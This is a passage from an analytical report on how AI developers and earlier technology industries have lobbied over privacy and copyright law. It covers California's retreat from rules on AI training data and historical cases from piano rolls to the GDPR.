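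The exemption does not cover a person's private messages, shopping history or chatbot prompts. It matters most to developers that rely on the open web, and Google's *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations* describes the company's models as "primarily trained on publicly available information". Companies with millions of users also hold a great deal of non-public data, and most of the argument in California has been about that data.

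California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, does apply to scraped data, but a summary would not tell the woman whether the developer had used her article. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who wants to check needs some form of access to the dataset, such as a way to ask whether it contains a particular page. The law does not require such access. Outsiders also can't tell from a finished model whether the people in its training data consented.

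### What Google asked for

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Google named copyright, privacy and patents as areas of law that "can impede appropriate access to data" for training. On privacy, it wanted laws with "exemptions for publicly available information" and a federal framework that would treat public and anonymous data differently from data that identify people.

Google's *Generative AI and Privacy Policy Recommendations* (2024) said that generative AI "requires use of personal information" and argued that developers could use such data responsibly if they added safeguards at each stage.

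California already exempts public information, so this part of the request would mostly preserve what developers have. The category of anonymous data could help them more, because if a federal law defined it broadly, a company might be able to strip the names from its users' conversations and train on the rest without privacy duties.

Google also asked for "a national approach to privacy", saying that differences between states create uncertainty and can slow innovation. A federal law would end those differences only if it overrode stricter state privacy laws, which Google did not explicitly request. In the same passage, it did ask the administration to support overriding state laws that affect frontier models.

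### California's privacy agency retreats

The CCPA requires the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decision-making, such as software that rejects job applicants. In November 2024 the agency also proposed rules on training. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would have required a business to carry out a risk assessment before using personal information to train AI capable of certain uses, including the operation of "generative models, such as large language models".

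The draft would also have let residents opt out of having their personal data used to train some systems, with no exceptions for businesses. The opt-out would have covered automated systems capable of making significant decisions about people, but the draft did not list generative models. A general chatbot can sort job applications, so its developer might still have had to offer the opt-out.

The draft rules would not have helped the woman in the newspaper article, because they applied only to personal information and the CCPA treats the information about her as public. They mattered for customers' chats, purchases and photographs.

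Technology and advertising trade groups fought California's draft privacy rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech, Advertisers Fight California Privacy Rule Proposal* (2025). Training was only part of their concern, since the rules would also have expanded people's right to opt out of targeted advertising, which earns Google and Meta most of their revenue.

The California Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to remove the training rules entirely. Its *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025) argues that the law lets the agency regulate a business's "use of automated decisionmaking technology", and that training a system involves no decision about any particular person. It also argues that legislators had considered and rejected several similar proposals, and that an unelected board should not revive them.

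The legal argument has some force, because the statute refers to use. But a right to refuse automated decisions does not affect information already in a model. The agency could also cite AB 1008, which since January 2025 has made clear that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. The Chamber replied that AB 1008 changed a definition and gave the agency no new powers.

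CalChamber also warned that opt-outs would make systems less fair, because a model needs training data that represent the people it will be used on. This is a real risk for systems such as facial recognition if people in one group opt out more than others. However, the Chamber did not show that enough people would opt out to make systems less fair, and a company could pay willing people from underrepresented groups for their data.

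On 19 February 2025, a day after the Chamber filed its comment, 18 members of the California Legislature (2025) told the agency in a letter on official letterhead that it "does not have authority to regulate any AI (generative or otherwise)". The lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Chamber had drafted the letter (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule*, 2025). A coalition representing companies such as Meta had also urged lawmakers to pressure the agency. Governor Gavin Newsom then wrote to the board to ask for lighter rules, according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*.

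The board of California's privacy agency removed the limits on using personal data for AI training in April. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reported that one member, Alastair Mactaggart, said the agency would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties" if the original rules passed. The privacy group EPIC (2025) blamed "immense pressure" from the industry, lawmakers and Governor Newsom, and asked the agency to restore the earlier text. The board adopted the weaker version on 24 July 2025 by five votes to none.

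The table shows how the privacy rules on training data changed. The final column draws on the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) and a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

| | Draft, November 2024 | Final rules, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative models | Risk assessment before training on personal information | No longer a reason for an assessment |
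| Other training that needs an assessment | AI capable of significant decisions, identifying people, biometric profiling or deepfakes | Training that the business intends for significant decisions, identity checks, biometric profiling, or emotion or facial recognition |
| Right to opt out of training | Yes, for automated systems capable of the uses in the row above | None |
| Notice before training | Business names the possible uses and the kinds of data | No separate notice |

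The change from "capable of" to "intends" considerably narrows the requirement for general models, which are capable of almost anything. But a business also needs an assessment if it intends to let others use the system for one of the listed purposes, so a developer that sells its chatbot to employers for hiring without human review may still have to do one.

Project DISCO, a blog run by the trade association CCIA, welcomed the final rules as a shift away from regulating what companies do with data they collect from their own customers. It argued that such use typically doesn't harm customers. That is plausible for a shop's sales records, but someone who describes an illness to a chatbot may not expect the developer to train on the conversation.

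This is some of the best evidence anywhere that lobbying on training data has worked. The Chamber asked for specific deletions, wrote a letter for legislators to sign, and got most of what it wanted on training. The agency acknowledged that it made several of the changes in response to public comments. It said it dropped generative models to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

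The campaign was not the only cause. Mactaggart, who helped write the ballot measure that created the agency, complained in November 2024 that the draft would require risk assessments from almost any business that uses software. He might still have pushed for narrower rules without the letter, but the board might not have backed him unanimously.

The agency noted that the CCPA may apply to personal information in AI systems "whether stated expressly or not", and said it might revisit some of the narrowed definitions. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, and until the end of that year to complete certain risk assessments.

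### Overriding the states

A federal law overriding state rules would spare developers from fighting each state separately. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and the provision's main supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

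The House version of the bar exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so the CCPA's ordinary rights to see and delete data would probably have survived. The bar would have blocked AB 2013, because that law applies only to generative AI and requires developers to document their data. It would also have blocked AB 412, the California bill on responding to individual copyright owners. Because the bar also covered automated decision systems, it would have threatened the privacy agency's rules.

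President Trump's executive order of December 2025 could not repeal state statutes, so it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. It also threatened some states' broadband funding. The order singled out laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and asked a federal regulator to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. AB 2013 is an obvious candidate for both provisions. The CCPA's general rights are a less likely target because they aren't specific to AI.

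The order also called for a proposal to Congress, and the White House sent its recommendations in March 2026. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Overriding state privacy laws would help developers less than overriding state disclosure rules, because the privacy laws already exempt much of the data developers scrape.

### A federal right to refuse

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let copyright owners sue over training, and would also let people sue developers that used their personal data without their express, informed consent. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the bill would also cover inferences about a person. A company could not make consent a condition of using its product unless it reasonably needed the data to run the product.

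In this respect the bill is stricter than the GDPR. Under it, Meta could not treat an unread notice as permission to train on its users' posts. A developer that scrapes the web would be worse off than Meta if the right covered published information. The IAPP expected the bill to face "an uphill climb", mainly because it would expose developers to many private lawsuits.

### Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea

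Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta on 2 July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' public posts, and threatened to fine it 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. Meta complained that the decision would set back innovation, as it had a few weeks earlier in Europe, where its pause lasted almost a year. The Brazilian authority lifted the ban on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object and leave out the data of under-18s.

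India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not apply to data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. A developer can therefore train on a blogger's posts about her own life without her consent. This exemption is narrower than California's. It would not cover the newspaper's article, because the woman in the planning dispute did not publish her own diagnosis. India's Act also has no general equivalent of legitimate interests, so a developer that scrapes news sites has fewer legal options there than in Europe. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to comply with most of the Act.

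Japanese law generally requires consent before a company collects sensitive data or passes personal data to another company. In 2025 Japan's privacy regulator proposed dropping that requirement when the recipient uses the data only to produce statistics, which it said included some AI development. Under the proposal, a hospital could give a developer patient records for training without asking each patient, as long as the developer did not use them to learn about individuals. Japan's copyright exception similarly depends on what the developer does with the material.

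South Korea's regulator issued guidance in July 2024 that lets developers rely on legitimate interests to train on public data, much as European regulators do. It has since proposed letting companies develop AI with personal data they collected for another purpose, such as customer records, if the regulator approves the project and its safeguards before training begins.

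## How did earlier technology industries change copyright law?

Piano-roll makers, cable companies, video-recorder sellers and internet providers all built businesses that depended on other people's copyrighted works, and rights holders accused most of them of piracy. All four eventually got legal protection, but the roll makers and cable companies had to pay for the works, and the internet providers had to help rights holders act against the providers' own customers.

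Wu (2004), in *Copyright's Communications Policy*, attributes these outcomes to what each newcomer needed. Until 1976 most newcomers delivered copyrighted works themselves and needed access to them, so disputes tended to end in compulsory licences. Later newcomers such as Sony sold equipment or connections and left the copying to their customers. They had no use for a licence, so they asked for safe harbours or similar protection from liability.

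In *Digital Copyright*, Litman (2006) writes that since 1905 Congress has mostly told the affected industries to bargain with each other and then enacted what they agreed. Companies that weren't part of the talks usually did badly, and so did the public. She also notes that each side starts by claiming that existing law already gives it what it wants, because anyone who asks for a change has to offer something in return. AI developers and rights holders both make this claim about existing law today.

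### Piano rolls

A player piano plays a tune automatically from holes punched in a paper roll. American companies made at least a million rolls in 1902 and paid composers nothing. Music publishers, who sold the songs as sheet music, had trouble stopping this under existing copyright law because courts had refused to treat perforated strips (in 1888) and phonograph records (in 1901) as copies of a song.

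In 1905 the Librarian of Congress invited authors, publishers and other established groups to meetings on a new copyright law, but not the makers of piano rolls or records. The resulting bill would have made unlicensed rolls and records illegal. At the hearings in 1906, the composer John Philip Sousa said that talking machines would "ruin the artistic development of music". The inventor G. Howlett Davis replied that the composer's work was "infinitesimal as compared with the work of the inventor".

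The roll makers' best argument concerned the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos. Aeolian had signed contracts with many publishers for the exclusive right to put their songs on rolls. The contracts would take effect if the law came to recognise such a right. Davis called the arrangement a "monopolistic octopus" with Aeolian as its head. If Congress had simply given publishers control over rolls, Aeolian could have shut its rivals out of much of American popular music.

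The publisher White-Smith sued the Apollo Company over piano rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". According to Cronin's *Musical Works in Dispute*, the publisher feared for its sheet-music profits. The Second Circuit ruled for Apollo in *White-Smith Music Pub. Co. v. Apollo Co* (1906), treating the holes in a roll as parts of a machine. The Supreme Court also ruled for Apollo in *White-Smith Music Co. v. Apollo Co* (1908), in an opinion by Justice Day, reasoning that a copy had to be something a person could read as music. Outsiders also filed briefs, with the composer Victor Herbert supporting the publisher and the instrument maker Wurlitzer supporting Apollo.

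The roll makers had won, but Congress was still considering bills that would reverse the result. At hearings in 1908, a songwriters' representative suggested that the industries settle the matter themselves, and the chairman of the House committee promised that a bill they agreed on would pass. The resulting Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers control over the first recording of a song, but then let anyone make another by paying them two cents a copy. This meant Aeolian could not buy exclusive rights to the whole market. Congress used this compulsory licence to address much the same worry that the Justice Department now has about licence fees for AI training.

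Some terms of the bargain worked poorly over time. The two-cent rate didn't change until 1978, while consumer prices rose about sixfold. The Act also let coin-operated machines play music without paying. This exemption mattered little until manufacturers built the jukebox industry on it.

Film companies, by contrast, lost in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Kalem Company had infringed copyright by filming the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission, and Kalem paid $25,000 to settle. The film industry then asked Congress to limit damages in such cases, negotiated with theatre owners who objected, and got its amendment in 1912. An AI developer that loses on fair use could also ask Congress to limit its damages.

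### Cable television

In the late 1940s the first cable companies put up tall aerials and ran wires to homes that couldn't receive television. Broadcasters gained viewers from this, but they became hostile once cable companies also began bringing in stations from distant cities, which split the local audience that advertisers were paying for.

Copyright owners had the right to control public performances for profit, but it was unclear whether relaying a broadcast counted as one. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled against a hotel that relayed radio music to its guests' rooms. But in 1968 it ruled for a cable company in *Fortnightly v. United Artists*, reasoning that a cable system resembled a viewer's aerial. It took the same view in *Teleprompter v. CBS* in 1974, although Teleprompter imported some signals from as far as 450 miles away.

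Despite those victories, cable companies remained restricted because the broadcasters had been more successful with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. In 1966 the FCC barred cable systems from importing signals into the 100 largest television markets unless they got a waiver, which depended on the consent of local stations. One study found that the stations agreed only once between 1968 and 1972. Wu thinks the stations were probably trying to hurt a rival by denying it programming, and treats the episode as a warning about letting established companies decide whether a new technology may use their material.

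The main trade associations reached a compromise in 1971 under which cable companies would accept copyright liability and the FCC would loosen its rules. Some large cable operators rejected the deal, and broadcasters tried once more to win outright in the Supreme Court. After that failed, Congress created a compulsory licence in 1976. Cable systems could keep relaying programmes if they paid royalties on imported signals and did not alter the advertisements.

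The FCC dropped its last major import limits in 1980. Cable subscribers grew from nearly 10 million in 1975 to nearly 40 million in 1985. By 1997 the industry had paid about $2.3 billion for broadcast signals. It had given up free use of programmes, which the Supreme Court had twice allowed, because it wanted access to the cities more. AI developers might make a similar trade if they wanted something else from Congress badly enough, such as a law overriding state AI rules.

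The cable licence was too narrow to cover satellite television. Cable companies and broadcasters had fought each other for two decades, but they united against satellite companies. According to Litman, the licence that satellite companies got in 1988 charged them much higher fees than cable companies paid, and let them supply the national networks only to homes that couldn't get them by aerial or cable. If today's largest developers and publishers negotiated a licence for AI training, later start-ups might get similar treatment.

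### Home recording

Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in November 1975 and advertised it as a way to watch one detective series without missing another. Universal and Disney sued a year later. The Copyright Act had no explicit exception for taping television at home, and in 1981 a federal appeals court held Sony liable for its customers' copying. The appeals court suggested that the trial court could ban the machine or order Sony to pay royalties.

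Within a day, electronics companies had asked Congress for a complete exemption for home taping, and film studios had asked for a royalty. Jack Valenti, head of the Motion Picture Association, told a House committee that the video recorder was to film producers and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone".

Manufacturers, wholesalers and shops formed the Home Recording Rights Coalition, which called itself a grass-roots campaign for consumers. Litman points out that its members also made a lot of money from selling recorders. But recorder owners did stand to lose something, and the Coalition could reach them through local dealers. In the following years, it also lobbied against bills to ban video rental and machines with two tape decks.

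The Supreme Court decided *Sony v. Universal* in January 1984 by five votes to four. It held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, and that a company could sell a copying machine if the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Congress never imposed the royalty. Income from video cassettes later grew to match income from cinema tickets, so the film studios Valenti represented profited from the machine he had opposed.

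Record companies did better with digital tape, which can make perfect copies of copies. They delayed the new recorders' release in the United States until manufacturers agreed to a deal, which Congress enacted as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Manufacturers and importers had to pay a levy of 2% on digital audio recorders and 3% on blank media, and the recorders had to include a system that blocked copies of copies. In return, copyright owners could not sue over consumers' private music recordings.

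The levy raised little because the negotiators had tied it to digital tape recorders, and most consumers bought other devices instead. The Act did not cover ordinary computers, and in 1999 an appeals court held that it did not cover an early portable MP3 player either.

### Internet providers

In September 1995 the Clinton administration published a policy paper arguing that internet providers were already liable when customers used their networks to infringe copyright. Providers could not inspect everything that passed through their systems, and damages could run into billions of dollars. Later that year, a trial court in California ruled that a provider called Netcom was not directly liable merely for running its service, but could still be liable if it knew about an infringing post and did nothing. Providers feared that other judges would disagree, so they wanted Congress to write the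 court's rule into law.

Film and record companies wanted a ban on breaking the digital locks that protect their works. The Clinton administration got a mild version into an international treaty in 1996, and Congress then had to decide how to implement it. The telephone companies, which also sold internet access, had enough influence to block the implementing bill, and their representative, Roy Neel, said they would do so unless it limited internet providers' liability for copyright infringement.

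The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which President Clinton signed in October 1998, was a compromise between the two sides. It gave film and record companies a ban on breaking the digital locks that protect their works. The ban can apply even if the person then uses the work lawfully, and Canadian news publishers are now relying on it against Anthropic. The Act also gave online service providers a safe harbour, so they are not liable for material that customers post if they remove it when a copyright owner complains. Providers must also identify customers in response to a valid legal demand.

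Ordinary users got very little. A person close to the negotiations told Litman that a Senate staff member had proposed protecting people who merely browse the web at home, but neither side was enthusiastic. The providers saw no need for it as long as they themselves were protected. Libraries, which took part in the negotiations, got several narrow exceptions.

### Book scanning

Search engines copy web pages to build their indexes, and by 2007 US appeals courts had accepted thumbnail images in search results as fair use. Google tested whether that reasoning also covered whole books by scanning them from university libraries, a project it announced in December 2004. People could search the full text and see short extracts. The Authors Guild and a group of publishers sued in 2005.

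In 2008 the parties proposed a settlement. Google would pay $125 million and could sell access to out-of-print books, sharing the revenue with the copyright owners, unless they opted out. Because the case was a class action, the settlement would have bound authors who had never heard of it, including those nobody could find. It would have worked like extended collective licensing, except that only Google would have received the license.

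The Justice Department and some of Google's competitors objected, and Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. He thought it would give Google a large advantage over rivals and reward it for copying without permission, and that Congress, rather than "private, self-interested parties", should decide what to do about unclaimed books. Congress had already considered bills on the subject but passed none. According to Litman, Congress had relied on such parties for most of its copyright legislation since 1905.

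Google then won without paying the authors anything. Chin ruled in 2013 that the scanning was fair use, the appeals court in New York agreed in October 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. The appeals judges accepted copying entire books because a search tool needs the whole text. They also stressed that the extracts were too short and scattered to replace a book. That second point is harder for AI developers to use, because their models, unlike a search index, can write a competing novel.

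### Platforms and uploads

Rights holders tried to go beyond the 1998 bargain with two bills in 2011, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills would have let courts order American payment companies and advertisers to cut off foreign pirate sites, and search engines to remove links to them. As first written, they would also have had internet providers block the sites. Film studios, record labels and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bills, while Google, Facebook and many smaller internet companies opposed them.

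On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia shut its English site for a day and Google put a protest on its home page, both in opposition to the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act. Google said that seven million people signed its petition. Two days later, congressional leaders shelved both bills, and the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act did not change.

Platforms ran a similar campaign in Europe and lost. Since 2000, EU law had protected websites that host other people's material, as long as they removed illegal items once they knew about them. Record labels complained that this protection let YouTube pay much less for music than subscription services did. In 2016 the European Commission proposed giving large upload sites more responsibility. YouTube urged its video creators to protest, about five million people signed a petition, and thousands marched in German cities. The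 European Parliament sent the text back for changes in July 2018 but passed the final version in March 2019 by 348 votes to 274.

Under Article 17 of the resulting directive, large upload platforms need permission for the copyrighted works their users post. A platform without permission is liable unless it has made its best efforts to get a licence and to block works that owners have identified. It must also remove infringing uploads quickly after an owner complains and try to stop them from reappearing. Small, new platforms have lighter duties. The same directive contains Article 4, the exception that AI developers now rely on, which drew almost no street protests.

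The platforms won in Washington and lost in Brussels, perhaps because in Brussels an American company was arguing against European musicians and publishers. The usual advantage of defending existing law can't explain the difference, because the platforms were defending it in both campaigns.

### AI beside the earlier cases

These cases make newcomers look more successful than they usually are, because most of the companies in them survived. Napster, a music-sharing company, lost in court in 2001 and closed its original service. Aereo, which sent broadcast television to customers over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court in 2014. It then asked for the compulsory licence that cable companies use, failed to get it, and went bankrupt within months.

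The table counts years from the first lawsuit or official proposal to the main result.

| Case | Who decided | What rights holders got | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piano rolls | Supreme Court, 1908; Congress, 1909 | Two cents a copy | 21 |
| Cable television | Supreme Court, 1968 and 1974; Congress, 1976 | Royalties on imported signals | Nearly 20 |
| Home recording | Supreme Court, 1984 (video); Congress, 1992 (digital audio) | Nothing for video; a levy on digital audio | 7 for video |
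| Internet providers | Congress, 1998 | Removal of infringing posts; ban on breaking digital locks | 3 |
| Book scanning | Appeals court, 2015 | Nothing for the authors who sued | 10 |
| Platforms, United States | Congress, 2012 | Nothing | Under 1 |
| Platforms, EU | EU legislators, 2019 | Licences or blocking of uploads | Under 3 |
| AI training, United States | Courts divided; no act of Congress | Some voluntary licences; $1.5 billion from Anthropic over pirated books | Over 6, unfinished |

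In Wu's terms, AI developers resemble the roll makers and cable companies more than Sony, because they do the copying themselves and can't build their products without the works. His account therefore suggests that the result will be a compulsory licence, which most developers and rights holders say they don't want. The roll makers and cable companies agreed to pay after winning in court because they still had something to fear or gain from the government. Sony and Google could carry on without further help, and didn't pay. A final victory on fair use might leave AI developers in the same position as Sony and Google.

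Rights holders can also win in court and still lose the power to refuse a licence. Courts ruled in the 1920s that radio stations needed permission to broadcast music, and the songwriters' society ASCAP began charging them. The stations lobbied Congress and state legislatures for years, then boycotted ASCAP's songs in 1941, while the Justice Department brought an antitrust case. A 1950 court order required ASCAP to offer licences to every station and allowed a judge to set the fee if the two sides couldn't agree.

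Radio is also a close parallel to AI in the incentives of copyright owners. The songwriters wanted the stations to succeed and pay them, whereas the broadcasters of the 1960s wanted to hold cable back. Most novelists and newspapers don't sell a rival AI model, so they have less reason to block the technology than the broadcasters had. Thomson Reuters is an exception, since Ross was trying to take its customers.

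Both sides now predict ruin, as both did in 1906 and 1982. Sousa and Valenti were wrong about the future of music and film, and Davis was wrong that paying composers would destroy the value of his inventions. Their errors are a reason to distrust the most extreme forecasts about AI, but they don't show that authors have nothing to fear. A roll of "Kentucky Babe" still played the composer's tune, so a law could require payment to the copyright owner for each copy, but if chatbots harm novelists through market dilution, there is no such copy to charge for.

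Developers also can't point to a threatened user habit, as Sony and Wikipedia could. People who taped television knew what a ban would take from them. Someone who uses a chatbot may never notice whether the developer licensed its training data, unless the price rises or a court takes the service away. Chamber of Progress and similar groups can speak for users in general, but they have fewer angry users to recruit against a rule on training.

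Like AI developers, piano-roll makers and Google made millions of copies before the law was settled. But the roll makers had to make a new copy for every sale, so in 1909 Congress could make them pay for future copies and exempt older songs. AI developers have already copied the works used to train today's models and can keep selling access to those models without copying the works again. A payment rule that covered only new training would therefore favour companies that already have a good model over those that have yet to build one.

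## How did earlier technology industries change privacy law?

People whose data a company collects can rarely sue or bargain with it, as composers and film studios could with companies that used their work, because most never find out and each loses little. Regulators and campaign groups have usually had to act for them. In the United States, advertising companies avoided federal privacy rules in 2001, broadband companies did so in 2017, and Amazon drafted a state privacy law in Virginia. In Europe, industry failed to stop the GDPR but opposed a proposed companion law on electronic communications until it was abandoned.

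### Online advertising, 1998 to 2001

In the late 1990s, advertising networks such as DoubleClick began tracking people across websites with cookies, small files stored on a visitor's computer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judged websites by four principles: sites should tell people what they collect, offer a choice about further uses, let people see their data and keep it secure.

In 1998 the FTC found that 92% of the websites in its sample collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. It asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy online, which Congress passed that year, but gave companies time to regulate themselves on everything else. A year later, a survey found that only 10% of sites had disclosures that touched on all four of the FTC's privacy principles (notice, choice, access and security). Most of the commissioners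 still wanted to wait before seeking a broader law.

By early 2000, 88% of sites posted some kind of privacy disclosure. But only 20% of those that collected personal information followed all four principles even in part, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy Online* (2000). Companies had mostly taken the easiest step, publishing a policy. In May the commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a general law on online privacy.

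Eight advertising networks, with over 90% of the market, were meanwhile negotiating a code with officials. They called themselves the Network Advertising Initiative. The Federal Trade Commission (2000) set out the code's main terms that July:

- A network needed a person's consent before it attached their name to a record it had already collected anonymously.
- If it planned to use named data in future, it had to give prominent notice and let people opt out.
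- For anonymous tracking, a notice in the website's privacy policy and an opt-out were enough.

The networks also promised not to build profiles from named people's sensitive medical or financial data, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Online Profiling* (2000). The FTC praised the code but still wanted a law, because the code could not bind companies that had not joined, new companies or members that left. Commissioner Orson Swindle disagreed and wanted to try the code first.

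Congress passed no such law, and in October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) called for "more law enforcement, not more laws" and promised 50% more resources for privacy. He pointed out that a recent finance law had produced a "blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He saw little reason to regulate data collected online more strictly than data collected in shops, and wanted better evidence on costs.

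Industry had supplied plenty of cost estimates that spring. Trade groups released a study that put the cost of limiting data sharing at $17 billion a year for 90 institutions, according to eWEEK's *Corporate Privacy* (2001). Another study, sponsored by a technology association, put the cost of internet privacy laws at $30 billion or more. In *New Study Substantially Overstates Costs of Internet Privacy Protections* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire found serious flaws in the second study. Muris acknowledged that the costs were in dispute, so he did not simply adopt the industry's figures.

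Companies were also divided. America Online, Intel and Hewlett-Packard wanted basic federal rules, while the data company Experian opposed them. The change of president probably did more than lobbying to end the FTC's request, but self-regulation had given the commissioners a reason to wait through 1998 and 1999.

The code soon lost most of its members, and only two companies belonged by 2002, according to *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), a critical review for a privacy group. The dotcom crash probably explains some of the fall, but Dixon also blames the reduced threat of legislation. The opt-out worked badly too, because it was itself a cookie, and people who cleared their cookies erased their refusal. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission concluded that the industry's efforts on privacy had been "too slow" and had not protected people adequately.

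### Broadband, 2016 to 2017

An internet provider carries all of a household's traffic and can usually see which sites the household visits. In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted three to two to require providers to get customers' consent before selling their browsing history, location or app use. Two weeks later, Republicans won the White House and kept control of Congress.

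Kindy interviewed congressional staff and lobbyists for *How Congress dismantled federal Internet privacy rules*, a *Washington Post* account of the repeal. Within weeks of the election, trade groups were looking for members of Congress to sponsor it. "The administration and Congress did not come to us," said Julie Kearney of the Consumer Technology Association. The trade groups also proposed using the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority cancel a recent regulation and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law.

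Jon Leibowitz, who had chaired the FTC when it criticised self-regulation in 2010, co-chaired the providers' coalition that led the campaign. The groups approached Senator Jeff Flake and Representative Marsha Blackburn, who already opposed the rules. On 1 March 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article under Flake's name that made the same arguments, in similar phrases, as an industry letter to Congress. He introduced the repeal hours later.

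Providers were also lobbying the FCC, which now had a Republican majority. Nine trade associations had asked it to suspend the rules, and on 1 March it suspended the data-security requirements, a day before they were due to take effect, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Order Granting Stay Petition in Part* (2017). The consent rules had not taken effect either. But the repeal did remove one rule that had been in force since January, which forbade providers to refuse service to customers who would not give up their privacy rights, according to Faegre Drinker's *FCC stays portion of broadband privacy rules*.

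The Senate voted 50 to 48 to repeal the FCC rule, the House followed, and President Trump signed the repeal on 3 April. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 115-22* (2017) is one sentence long and gives the whole rule "no force or effect".

The providers' best argument was that Google and Facebook sold advertising under looser FTC rules. Congress could have removed that difference by applying the stricter rules to everyone. Trade groups for Google and Facebook joined the campaign partly because they feared Congress might one day do so.

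Telecoms companies spent more than $123 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2016, while some of the most active groups on the other side spent just over $1 million (Arbel, 2017, *Telecom lobbying muscle kills privacy rules*). But campaign donations didn't reliably predict the votes. Steny Hoyer, a senior House Democrat, had received more than $1.3 million from the industry over his career and still opposed the repeal, as did every other Democrat who voted. Flake said in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval of a Rule* (2017) that he had studied the issue for more than a year, so the lobbyists probably didn't change his mind. The lobbyists gave members who already agreed with them a procedure and some of the wording.

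### The GDPR, 2012 to 2016

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace a 1995 data-protection directive. Members of the European Parliament tabled about 4,000 amendments. Max Schrems, then a law student, noticed that some of them closely resembled papers from Amazon, eBay and other lobbyists. When he asked members about the amendments, they often could not remember proposing them, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*.

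LobbyPlag, a website launched in February 2013, compared the amendments with lobbying papers and displayed the matches. It soon found 64 identical passages, The Daily Dot reported. Three British Conservatives stood out, with lobbyists' text in 25% of Malcolm Harbour's amendments, 24% of Sajjad Karim's and 23% of Giles Chichester's, according to Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020).

One dispute over the EU's data protection proposal concerned profiling, the use of software to judge people, for example when a bank decides whether to lend. The Commission wanted a general ban on profiling that significantly affected someone, with exceptions. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham) wanted to replace "profiling" with "automated processing" and ban only measures that were unfair and discriminatory. Parliament's consumer committee adopted AmCham's version. EDRi objected in *Lobby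 groups take CTRL+V of data protection proposal* (2013) that such measures were probably already illegal.

The table follows five of the changes that EDRi traced to lobbying papers into the law the EU adopted in 2016.

| Change the consumer committee adopted | Who had asked for it | GDPR, 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker protection for pseudonymous data | AmCham and internet providers | Still personal data, though using codes counts as a safeguard |
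| Looser definition of consent | Amazon and eBay | Needs a clear action, but need not be "explicit" for ordinary data |
| Narrower limits on profiling | AmCham | Limits cover fully automated decisions with serious effects, fair or unfair |
| Less independence for companies' data-protection officers | AmCham and banks | Companies may not instruct these officers or dismiss them for doing their job |
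| Weaker penalties | AmCham and DigitalEurope | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, double the Commission's proposal |

Consent was the only one of these five on which companies got part of what they wanted. One reason is that the consumer committee could only advise, while the civil liberties committee was in charge. Agence Europe's *Industry scores data protection points at EP* reported that the civil liberties committee had not yet published its amendments when LobbyPlag started. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who led Parliament's work on the law, then negotiated the thousands of amendments down to about a hundred compromises. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, had warned that counting lobbyists' amendments was "rather simplistic", and the outcome supports her view.

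In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from companies that were lobbying against the EU's proposed General Data Protection Regulation. The European Parliament approved its version of the law in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. Many companies also had a reason to accept strict rules, because they wanted a single European law to replace 28 national ones.

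The most useful provision companies kept was "legitimate interests", which dated from the 1995 directive. Albrecht's first draft would have largely limited it to listed situations, but the final law set no such limit and added that direct marketing may qualify. AI developers now rely on the same provision to train on scraped data.

### The ePrivacy Regulation, 2017 to 2025

A 2002 EU directive protects the confidentiality of communications and, since a 2009 amendment, has required consent for most cookies. In July 2016 telecoms and technology associations jointly asked the European Commission to repeal it. In January 2017 the Commission instead proposed a stricter replacement that would also cover messaging services such as WhatsApp.

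Parliament was ready to negotiate that October. The member states took until February 2021 to agree on a position, and talks with Parliament then stalled. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and newer laws had made the text outdated.

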